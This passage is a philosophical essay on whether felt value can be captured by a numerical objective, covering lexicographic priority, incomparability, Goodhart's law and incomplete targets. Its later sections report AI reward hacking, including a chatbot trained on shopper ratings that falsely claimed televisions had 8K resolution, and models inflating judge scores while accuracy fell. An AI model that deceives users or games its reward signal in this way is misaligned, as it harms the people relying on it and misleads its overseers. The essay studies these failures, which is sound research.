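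Numbers represent a ranking of options if better options always get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that a ranking must meet. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.

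For a finite list of options, these conditions are enough. We can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If Ann ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so 300, 2 and 1 would do just as well. Any process that picks the top of a finite, complete and transitive ranking therefore has a numerical objective, in the sense that somebody could write one down. Step 5 is true of such a process, but only because the numbers don't have to represent anything beyond the order of the options.

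Infinite sets of options need a third condition, which the economist Gérard Debreu made famous in the 1950s. There must be a set of benchmark options that we could number first, second, third and so on, such that whenever *x* is better than *y*, some benchmark lies between them or is equal to one of them. Mathematicians call this a countable order-dense subset. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, describes it as necessary and sufficient for numbers to represent a preference order.

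The condition is sufficient because we can use the benchmarks to build the numbers. We give the first benchmark a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. To score an option, we add the weights of all the benchmarks it beats and subtract the weights of all those that beat it. The weights add up to 1, so no score is infinite. If *x* is better than *y*, the benchmark between them gives *x* a higher score, because *x* beats it, or it beats *y*, or both. Lengths of time, for example, meet the condition. If one holiday is longer than another, we can write some length between them as a fraction of a day.

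### Why no real number can represent strict priority

Suppose we describe an option by a pair (*h*, *l*), where *h* is the amount of higher pleasure and *l* the amount of lower. Under strict priority, one pair is better than another if it has more *h*, or if it has the same *h* and more *l*. This ordering is complete and transitive, and it is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

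No weight on the higher pleasure, however large, gives scores that always match this ranking. Scoring each pair as 1,000,000*h* + *l*, for example, gives (1, 2) a score of 1,000,002 and (1.0000001, 1) only 1,000,001.1, although the second pair is better. A larger weight would fix this case but fail for a smaller difference in *h*.

Dean's lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* prove that every other method also fails if *h* can take any value along a continuous line.

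1. Suppose that a function *u* gives each pair a real number, with better pairs getting higher numbers.
2. At any level *a* of higher pleasure, (*a*, 2) is better than (*a*, 1). So *u*(*a*, 2) is greater than *u*(*a*, 1), which leaves an interval between them on the number line.
3. If *b* is a higher level than *a*, then (*b*, 1) is better than (*a*, 2), so *u*(*b*, 1) is greater than *u*(*a*, 2). The interval for *b* lies entirely above the interval for *a*, and no two intervals overlap.
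4. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Each level of *h* therefore has a rational number of its own.
5. There are more levels than rational numbers, so *u* cannot exist.

Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets supports the last step. We can list all the positive fractions by taking first those whose top and bottom add up to 2, then those that add up to 3, and so on, and we can fit the negative ones in between. But no list contains every point on a continuous line. Given any list of decimals between 0 and 1, we can write a new decimal as follows. Its first digit is 5, unless the first number on the list has 5 as its first digit, in which case we write 4. We choose its second digit in the same way from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list.

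The proof needs only two amounts of lower pleasure, 1 and 2, but it needs a continuum of higher pleasure. If higher pleasure comes in whole steps, we can use the score

*h* + *l*/(*l* + 1)

The second term grows as *l* grows but never reaches 1, so no amount of lower pleasure can outweigh a single step of the higher. A ranking that Mill might accept can therefore be represented by an ordinary numerical objective. This may be the more realistic case if people can distinguish only a limited number of levels of pleasure, as experiments on just noticeable differences suggest.

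Even with a continuum, numbers can represent strict priority, but one *real* number for each option is not enough. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, represents an option's utility by a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. Rizza (2015) uses one number per option but takes it from a larger number system. If that system contains a positive number ε smaller than every positive real number, *h* + ε*l* represents strict priority exactly, since no real amount of *l* can make ε*l* as large as a real difference in *h*.

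An optimiser needs none of this to choose from a finite list. Suppose it has four evenings to choose from:

| Evening | Higher pleasure | Lower pleasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A play | 3 | 1 | 3.50 |
| A play and supper | 3 | 4 | 3.80 |
| A talk with free wine | 2 | 9 | 2.90 |
| A banquet | 1 | 19 | 1.95 |

The optimiser keeps the first two evenings, which have the most higher pleasure, then picks the one with more lower pleasure. The score gives the same answer, but the optimiser doesn't have to calculate it. The method would also work if the levels were 3 and 3.0000001.

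An infinite list of options might have no best one, but this can happen with ordinary quantities too. If someone may have any amount of money less than £100, no amount is best, because a larger one is always available.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

Strict priority settles every comparison, but some rankings leave comparisons without an answer, and these are harder to turn into numbers. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, it is doubtful, for example, that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

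*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) discusses an argument that two things can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose you have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first tea, but it might still not taste better than the coffee. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would have to be better than the coffee too. So the coffee is neither better than the first tea, nor worse, nor equal to it.

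No single score can represent this. Of any two numbers, one is greater or they are equal. Since neither drink is better, we would have to give both the same score, say 5. The more fragrant tea would then score more than 5, which puts it above the coffee.

The natural objection is that one drink really is better, or they are equal, and you just cannot tell. This sounds plausible for complicated choices, such as between careers in law and philosophy, where an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer may not settle the matter. Chang chose drinks because you are the authority on which tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be missing. She also imagines a committee that carefully compares the past work of two philosophers and concludes that neither shows more talent. She thinks the members have positive evidence for this, not just a lack of evidence either way.

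She gives a more abstract version that does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Suppose two careers are very different, and a one-dollar change in salary can never turn the first from worse than the second into better. The first career is better if it pays enough and worse if it pays little enough, so there must be a salary in between at which it is neither. If the careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries differ by only a dollar, which contradicts the assumption.

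This looks like the old puzzle in which one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald, so a man with a full head of hair turns out to be bald. "Better" may simply be vague. Chang later agreed that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness, and she relies on further arguments to do so.

Most people who accept the argument conclude that the two options are incomparable. Chang thinks that some such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart's creativity with that of an imagined series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one small change in one respect cannot make comparable artists incomparable, Mozart is comparable with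 every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

The chain has a weakness, since many small steps might together have an effect that no single step has. But an optimiser faces the same difficulty whether the options are on a par or incomparable. In either case, a single set of scores would hide a gap in the ranking.

### Choosing what nothing beats

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thinks we can choose reasonably despite such gaps. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. If you may have the coffee, the first tea or the more fragrant tea, no drink is optimal. The coffee and the more fragrant tea are maximal, but the first tea is not, because the more fragrant one is better.

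In Sen's own example, which is much grimmer, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. A man called Ashraf can prevent only one. After thinking as hard as he can, he may conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still rank both above the destruction of all of Iraq, so he has good reason to prevent either and no reason to do nothing.

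Such gaps sometimes exist only because we have not finished thinking or gathering information. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that we often have to choose even if we have not finished judging. Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. One may well have been better, but the ass should have eaten either one rather than starve.

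A machine could find a maximal option on a finite list by starting with the first option, going through the rest in order, and swapping whenever the next one is better than the one it holds. If "better than" is transitive, nothing on the list is better than the option it holds at the end. This procedure never uses a score, so it is a counterexample to step 5 unless we insist that only processes with complete rankings are optimisers. But the result can depend on the order of the list. For example, the machine ends up with whichever comes first, the coffee or the more fragrant tea.

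Incomplete rankings also cause trouble when choices come one after another. Someone might swap the more fragrant tea for the coffee, which is no worse, and then swap the coffee for the less fragrant tea, which is no worse than the coffee but definitely worse than the tea she started with. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses losses of this general kind to argue that rational people must have complete preferences, and he rejects the reply that they could avoid the losses by sticking to a plan.

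His argument is about what a person should prefer, though, not how good things are. A woman might decide to treat the coffee as slightly better, so that nobody can exploit her, without believing that it tastes better. An optimiser could do the same by filling the gaps in its ranking with arbitrary scores. It would then always choose something that nothing else on the list beats, but some of its scores would express false judgments.

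Cycles in a ranking are a bigger problem for optimisation than gaps. Gustafsson imagines someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when she cannot taste a difference. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Every cup is worse than some other cup, so none is even maximal. If the goodness of experiences were cyclic in this way, optimisation would have no target. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, think that "better than" may not be transitive when different considerations matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means.

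### Strict priority under risk

Most real choices involve chance, and a ranking of the options alone is not enough to evaluate gambles. We would have to compare average scores, and giving the options new scores can reverse which average is higher even when the ranking stays the same, as it did for the happiness of the two towns.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by using preferences between gambles to fix the scores. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she likes it as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that takes a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, we can score Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1. The scores now represent differences as well as order, and she ranks gambles by their average score, which economists call expected utility.

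This works only if her preferences meet certain conditions. They must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means, roughly, that if she prefers one prospect to another, she still prefers it after we mix both with the same chance of some third prospect. The last condition is continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom. Marginal Revolution's *The Archimedean axiom* (2011) gives a formal version. If *p* is better than *q*, and *q* is better than *r*, there are probabilities α and β, both greater than 0 and less than 1, such that

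α chance of *p*, otherwise *r*, is better than *q*

*q* is better than β chance of *p*, otherwise *r*

The axiom rules out any good so great that every chance of it, however small, is better than a guaranteed lesser good. It also rules out any outcome so bad that no prize is worth the slightest risk of it. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* states the axiom in terms of a gamble between *p* and *r* that is exactly as good as *q*.

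Strict priority violates the second line. Let *p* be a play, *q* a good dinner and *r* an evening of nothing. Someone who always puts the chance of higher pleasure first will prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of the play, and otherwise nothing, to a guaranteed dinner. She would prefer any chance of the play greater than zero, so no β exists.

Nor can any set of real scores express her preferences as expected utility. Whatever scores we choose, the certain dinner has the higher average whenever

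β < (*u*(*q*) − *u*(*r*)) / (*u*(*p*) − *u*(*r*))

and the right-hand side is always greater than zero. This is true even though there are only three outcomes, because the probabilities form a continuum. The score *h* + *l*/(*l* + 1), for example, gives 1 to a play worth one step of higher pleasure, 0.5 to a dinner with *l* = 1, and 0 to nothing, so the dinner beats any gamble with less than an even chance of the play.

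A follower of Mill could accept that result. She would take a play over any number of dinners when both were certain, but would not give up a dinner for a tiny chance of a play. Her preferences would satisfy continuity, so strict priority violates the axiom only if it applies to chances as well as certain outcomes.

If it does apply to chances, an optimiser can still follow it by comparing the average amount of higher pleasure each gamble offers and using the average lower pleasure only to break ties. According to Nakamura, Melvin Hausner was the first to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to lexicographic preferences like these, in 1954. Gustafsson thinks he can show that violating any of the other three conditions exposes people to sure losses, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is "almost" of that kind.

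What counts against strict priority is how such an optimiser would behave. Nearly everything we do has some tiny effect on our chances of higher pleasure, so exact ties would hardly ever occur, and the optimiser would hardly ever consider dinner. It might try to avoid this by ignoring differences in probability of less than one percentage point:

| Option | Chance of the play | Lower pleasure |
|---|---|---|
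| *A* | 50.0% | 3 |
| *B* | 50.8% | 2 |
| *C* | 51.6% | 1 |

It would then prefer *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, because the chances are close and the first of each pair offers more of the lower pleasure. But it would prefer *C* to *A*, because the chances for those two differ by 1.6 points. Its preferences are therefore circular, like those of the woman with the sugar.

### A difference in kind is not enough

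Incomparability prevents a single score from representing the ranking, and it can leave an optimiser with several options and no reason to choose between them. Discontinuity, the sharp break in trade-offs that comes with strict priority, prevents an optimiser from using ordinary expected utility. If the value of experience has either feature, step 5 is false of some optimisers, since they can still choose without a real-valued objective. Sen's procedure and the dictionary method both work on any finite list, which answers anyone who defends step 6 by saying that these features make optimisation impossible.

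Neither feature follows from a difference in kind. Hearing a cello is nothing like lying in a warm bath, yet a man might consistently regard a minute of the cello as worth three minutes of the bath. His ranking has the score

3 × minutes of cello + minutes of bath

which is complete and continuous. The number 3 expresses how much he values one experience relative to the other, and does not imply that a sound contains three amounts of warmth. Sen makes a similar point about fruit. If he loves bananas and hates apples, he can choose a banana without worrying that no common unit measures both.

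Discontinuity does not require a difference in kind either. A mother might give her child's pleasure strict priority over her own, even when they are enjoying the same ice cream and it tastes the same to both. Incomparability seems to arise when options differ in several respects, but those respects need not be different kinds of experience. Chang notes that her argument works just as well for two careers in law, one in the public interest and one for corporations.

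Mill himself denied that pleasures are all of one kind, and he thought pain always differs in kind from pleasure. In the same passage, he left it to people who had felt both to judge whether a particular pleasure was worth a particular pain.

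## Can a measurable target stand in for felt value?

Even if all pleasures belong on one scale of value, nobody can measure that value directly. Optimisers work from things people can record, such as survey answers, clicks or sales. Step 6 of the six-step argument therefore depends on whether such records can track what people feel.

*The Map and the Territory* argues that human flourishing is qualitative and metrics are quantitative, so no finite set of metrics can capture it. Using a welfare metric is like describing a symphony only by its average volume. The metric usually rises and falls with welfare, but optimizing for it can raise the score without improving welfare. A system that maximises happiness scores could train people to answer 10 out of 10, make them remember being happy, or stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: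 a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The essay combines two claims. The first is that a measure is not the thing it measures. This is true, but it is also true of thermometers, and thermostats still keep houses warm. The second is that when someone tries hard to raise a measure, it stops tracking the thing it measures. For example, a caretaker whose pay depends on a thermometer reading could hold a candle under the bulb and leave the house cold. The reading and the temperature of the house are both quantities, so the contrast between quality and quantity doesn't explain this failure. The essay's longer companion, *On moral responsibility*, allows that this contrast may come from the limits of human thought, and the second claim could be true even if it does.

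### When a target goes wrong

Suppose we have ten units of effort to split between two goods, *x* and *y*, and the true value of the result is √*x* + √*y*. Each additional unit of a good then adds less value than the one before.

| *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An optimiser that maximises *x* alone moves down the table. If it starts at the top, anyone who checks its work early on will find *x* and true value rising together. But it continues past the best split and ends at 3.16.

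If the target is an increasing function of true value, such as its cube, the equal split scores about 89 and every other split scores less, so the optimiser chooses the equal split and gets the full 4.47. The cube doesn't measure the amount of value or show how much of it came from *x*. For example, (2, 8) and (8, 2) get the same score. This loss of detail does no harm here, because the cube ranks the options in the same order as true value.

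Wahi (2026) makes a similar point about language models in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If a scoring system adds the same constant to the true quality of every answer, every score is wrong, but the highest-scoring answers are still the best ones.

A target can also be a good guide to most options and still rank the wrong one first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question:

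| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In a sample of the system's ordinary answers, the correlation between quality and score would be about 0.88. Yet an optimiser would always give the third answer, the worst one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that results depend mainly on how accurately a target scores the best answers, rather than on its overall accuracy. This example suggests that the target must also avoid overrating bad answers, even rare ones.

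### What happens to the things a target leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied targets that omit at least one thing people care about. In their model, the state of the world is a list of amounts, one for each thing people care about. More of anything on the list is better, and each amount has a minimum. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, more of one thing means less of another. The target increases with each amount it includes.

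If the optimiser settles on a final state, everything the target omits is provably at its minimum. Suppose some omitted good were still above its minimum. The optimiser could then take a little of it away and use the freed resources to produce more of something the target counts. This would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement.

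Suppose that no amount can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and variety and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The system could at first raise the total to 20, with all four amounts at 5. But it would end with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and variety and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

In other cases, losing all of an omitted good might be worth it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem therefore gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for any level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and that our resources allow, ignoring the minimum amounts, is compact. Roughly, this means that if we keep changing the world in any one direction, we eventually run out of resources or fall below the chosen level. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete target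 will take us below any level we name, provided that some omitted good can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because omitted goods may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. In the square-root example, suppose we start with two units each of *x* and *y* and leave the other six unused. The value is 2.83. An optimiser that maximises only *x* will raise the value to 3.16, which is below the best possible value but above the starting one.

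The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If the threshold for "good enough" is below that limit, every state meets it, so we could reduce one of the goods forever without leaving the set of good-enough states. We can always convert an unlimited scale of value to one between 0 and 1 while keeping every state in the same order. An optimiser with an incomplete target would do the same things under either scale, and the results would be worse than the starting point in exactly the same cases. So whether such a target leaves us worse off cannot depend on a condition that holds for one scale and fails for the other.

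Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance:** In every best possible state, at least one omitted good is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** Some omitted good is above its minimum now, and every possible state where that good is at its minimum is worse than the present.

Under Minimal Balance, fully maximising the target does not bring us to the best state, and under Actual Balance it leaves us worse off than we were at the start. Both conditions hold if we start from the equal split of ten units, since no split without *y* is worth more than 3.16. If we start with two units of each good, with six unused, only Minimal Balance holds.

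These conditions do not require value to come in amounts. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance only that we can rank states, even if the ranking has gaps. Someone who thinks many pleasures are incomparable can therefore accept that incomplete targets are dangerous. But the results only describe where optimisation ends, so we can't use them to predict how soon it starts doing harm.

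A target can also fail without leaving anything out. The sum *x* + *y* includes both goods, but it is 10 for every split in the table, so an optimiser that maximised it could choose the worst split as easily as the best.

### Correcting the target along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted goods fixed. If we start with two units of each good and six unused, and the optimiser raises *x* without changing *y*, it stops at *x* = 8 and *y* = 2. The value is then 4.24 instead of 3.16.

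They also suggest changing the target as circumstances change. If we have one unit of *x* and nine of *y*, moving a unit from *y* to *x* gains 0.41 and loses 0.17, so *x* is a good target for now. Each further move gains less and loses more, and we should stop when we have equal amounts of the two.

Neth objects that both methods require us to measure the omitted goods, and we usually leave goods out of a target because we can't measure them. A less demanding method is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, even if we can't say by how much. This seems promising for felt value because people can often tell us that they feel worse, although an optimiser may be able to influence what they tell us.

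Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found an effect of this kind when they trained a chatbot to advise shoppers. Each shopper wanted a product with a certain feature, but had to rely on the chatbot to learn which products had it. The shopper then chose one of three products, or none, and rated the service. The researchers scored the outcome separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid £500 when £400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

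Researchers trained a chatbot to give the advice that shoppers preferred at the end of the conversation. As training went on, the shoppers' ratings rose, but their outcomes got steadily worse until their average outcome score was negative. In one case, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two of the three televisions had it when none did.

Liang and colleagues then trained a chatbot on judgments that shoppers made after seeing a simulation of how their purchase turned out. This time, both ratings and outcomes improved.

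Another language model played the shoppers during training, so perhaps nobody felt satisfied or disappointed. The ratings also failed to track a number that Liang and colleagues calculated from prices and features, and a better measure solved the problem. So the experiment supports the claim that measures fail under pressure, but it doesn't show that feelings are especially hard to measure.

Other trained systems have failed in similar ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model using scores from an automated judge and tested it on difficult medical questions. The judge's score climbed to 72%. The score from a stronger judge rose with it to 31.2% and then fell, as true value does in the square-root example. The stronger judge was also a language model and could have been wrong. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a failure on legal questions with known answers.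 The model's training score rose while its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 questions it had not seen in training.

### What each theory of mind implies

If experience supervenes on computation, some rule connects each relevant computation with how good or bad it feels. A measure that applied this rule correctly would track felt value perfectly, leaving aside how to count experiences and how to tell which computation a machine is running. The theorem about omitted goods would not apply to such a measure, because the proof assumes that an optimiser can remove an omitted good while keeping what the target measures. Nobody can remove a feeling while keeping a computation that guarantees it.

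It makes no difference here whether the feeling is identical to the computation or only accompanies it by a law of nature, as Chalmers believes, because no optimiser can change the laws of nature. Step 1 of the six-step argument could therefore be true and step 6 false. But nobody knows the rule linking computation to feeling, and it may be too complicated to write down. A measure based on it would also have to examine what goes on inside a system, because a system could produce smiles or survey answers without the right computation.

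On other theories, experience depends on something more than computation, such as life, chemistry or the way physical parts affect one another. A measure could still track felt value if it took the extra ingredient into account, but a measure that ignored it could mislead. Suppose that 1,000 units of energy can support either ten happy days for living people or 1,000 different happy days for simulated people. The table gives the number of happy days that somebody would feel.

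| How we use the energy | If simulated people have feelings | If simulated people feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All on simulations | 1,000 | 0 |
| All on living people | 10 | 10 |
| Half on each | 505 | 5 |

A measure that doesn't distinguish brains from chips gives the simulations a score of 1,000 in both columns. If simulated people feel nothing, an optimiser using this measure would replace ten happy days with none and record a hundredfold improvement.

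In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a future society with great wealth and advanced technology but nobody conscious to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". He imagined it arising from economic competition rather than from a faulty measure of welfare. *Superintelligence 18* summarises the passage as saying that artificial minds might not be conscious if consciousness isn't the most effective way for them to earn wages. A market that selects minds by their earnings is also optimising for a criterion that leaves out experience.

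Computational functionalists should worry about this future too, because the minds that earn the most might not run the right computations.

If simulated people do have feelings, a measure that counts only living brains makes the opposite mistake by giving their suffering no weight. An optimiser that used it might run millions of miserable programs to make a few living people slightly more comfortable.

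Someone who doesn't know whether simulated people have feelings could weight the two columns by their probabilities. Spending all the energy on simulations then has the higher expected total whenever the chance that they have feelings is above 1%. At 2%, the expected total is 20 happy days instead of 10, so maximising it means accepting a 98% chance of a world without any experience. Many people would prefer to divide the energy and be sure of at least five happy days, but that doesn't maximise the expected total.

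Illusionists have less trouble with measurement because they think a pain is made up of reactions and judgments, which scientists can study from outside. They still have to explain why those reactions matter. If Tomasik is right that we partly decide which algorithms count as conscious, the facts don't fully determine what a measure of felt value should track, and its designer has to make some of those decisions.

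The most pessimistic possibility is that physical facts and the laws of nature together don't determine what anyone experiences. Two people could then be physically identical, in identical surroundings, while one was in bliss and the other in agony. No physical measure of feeling would be reliable, but neither would human judgment, since a friend who judges how you feel from your face and voice also relies on physical signs. Hardly anyone holds this view, even among Cartesian dualists. On a milder version, physical states make some feelings more likely than others without determining which occur. A measure could then be right on average but wrong about particular people.

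### Value that is not felt

Even a perfect measure of feelings would be an incomplete target if other things matter too. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that they do. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reasons not to plug in. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

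If Nozick is right about the experience machine, contact with reality is one of the valuable things that a measure of feelings leaves out. Even with a perfect measure of feelings, an optimiser would put everyone in the machine's tanks if they produced good experiences using fewer resources than real lives did.

Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can reply that we may dislike the machine because we'd be giving up the life we know. They can reverse the story by asking whether you would disconnect if you learned that you had spent your whole life in the machine. If you would hesitate, attachment to your present life may explain part of your reluctance in Nozick's version, though not necessarily all of it.

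Nozick's story also helps distinguish the examples in *The Map and the Territory*. Training people to answer 10 out of 10 raises the score without making them feel any better, so the score fails as a measure of feeling. Stimulating their pleasure centres might make them feel good enough to match the score. Someone who still objects to the stimulation must think that flourishing involves more than pleasure, and a better measure of pleasure would not answer that objection.

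Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish well-being from momentary feeling but do not commit to one theory of well-being. They point out that a woman in labour may be in great pain but extremely happy, and that some philosophers follow Aristotle in identifying well-being with a flourishing, virtuous life. They want chatbot companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. It would use later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these outcomes.

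Asking people later could reveal that a shopper was disappointed with a new television that lacked 8K resolution. But people in the tanks of Nozick's machine would say they had no regrets and were making excellent progress, so asking them would not reveal anything wrong with their lives. We would have to check whether the novels they remembered writing existed, which is much easier than measuring a feeling.
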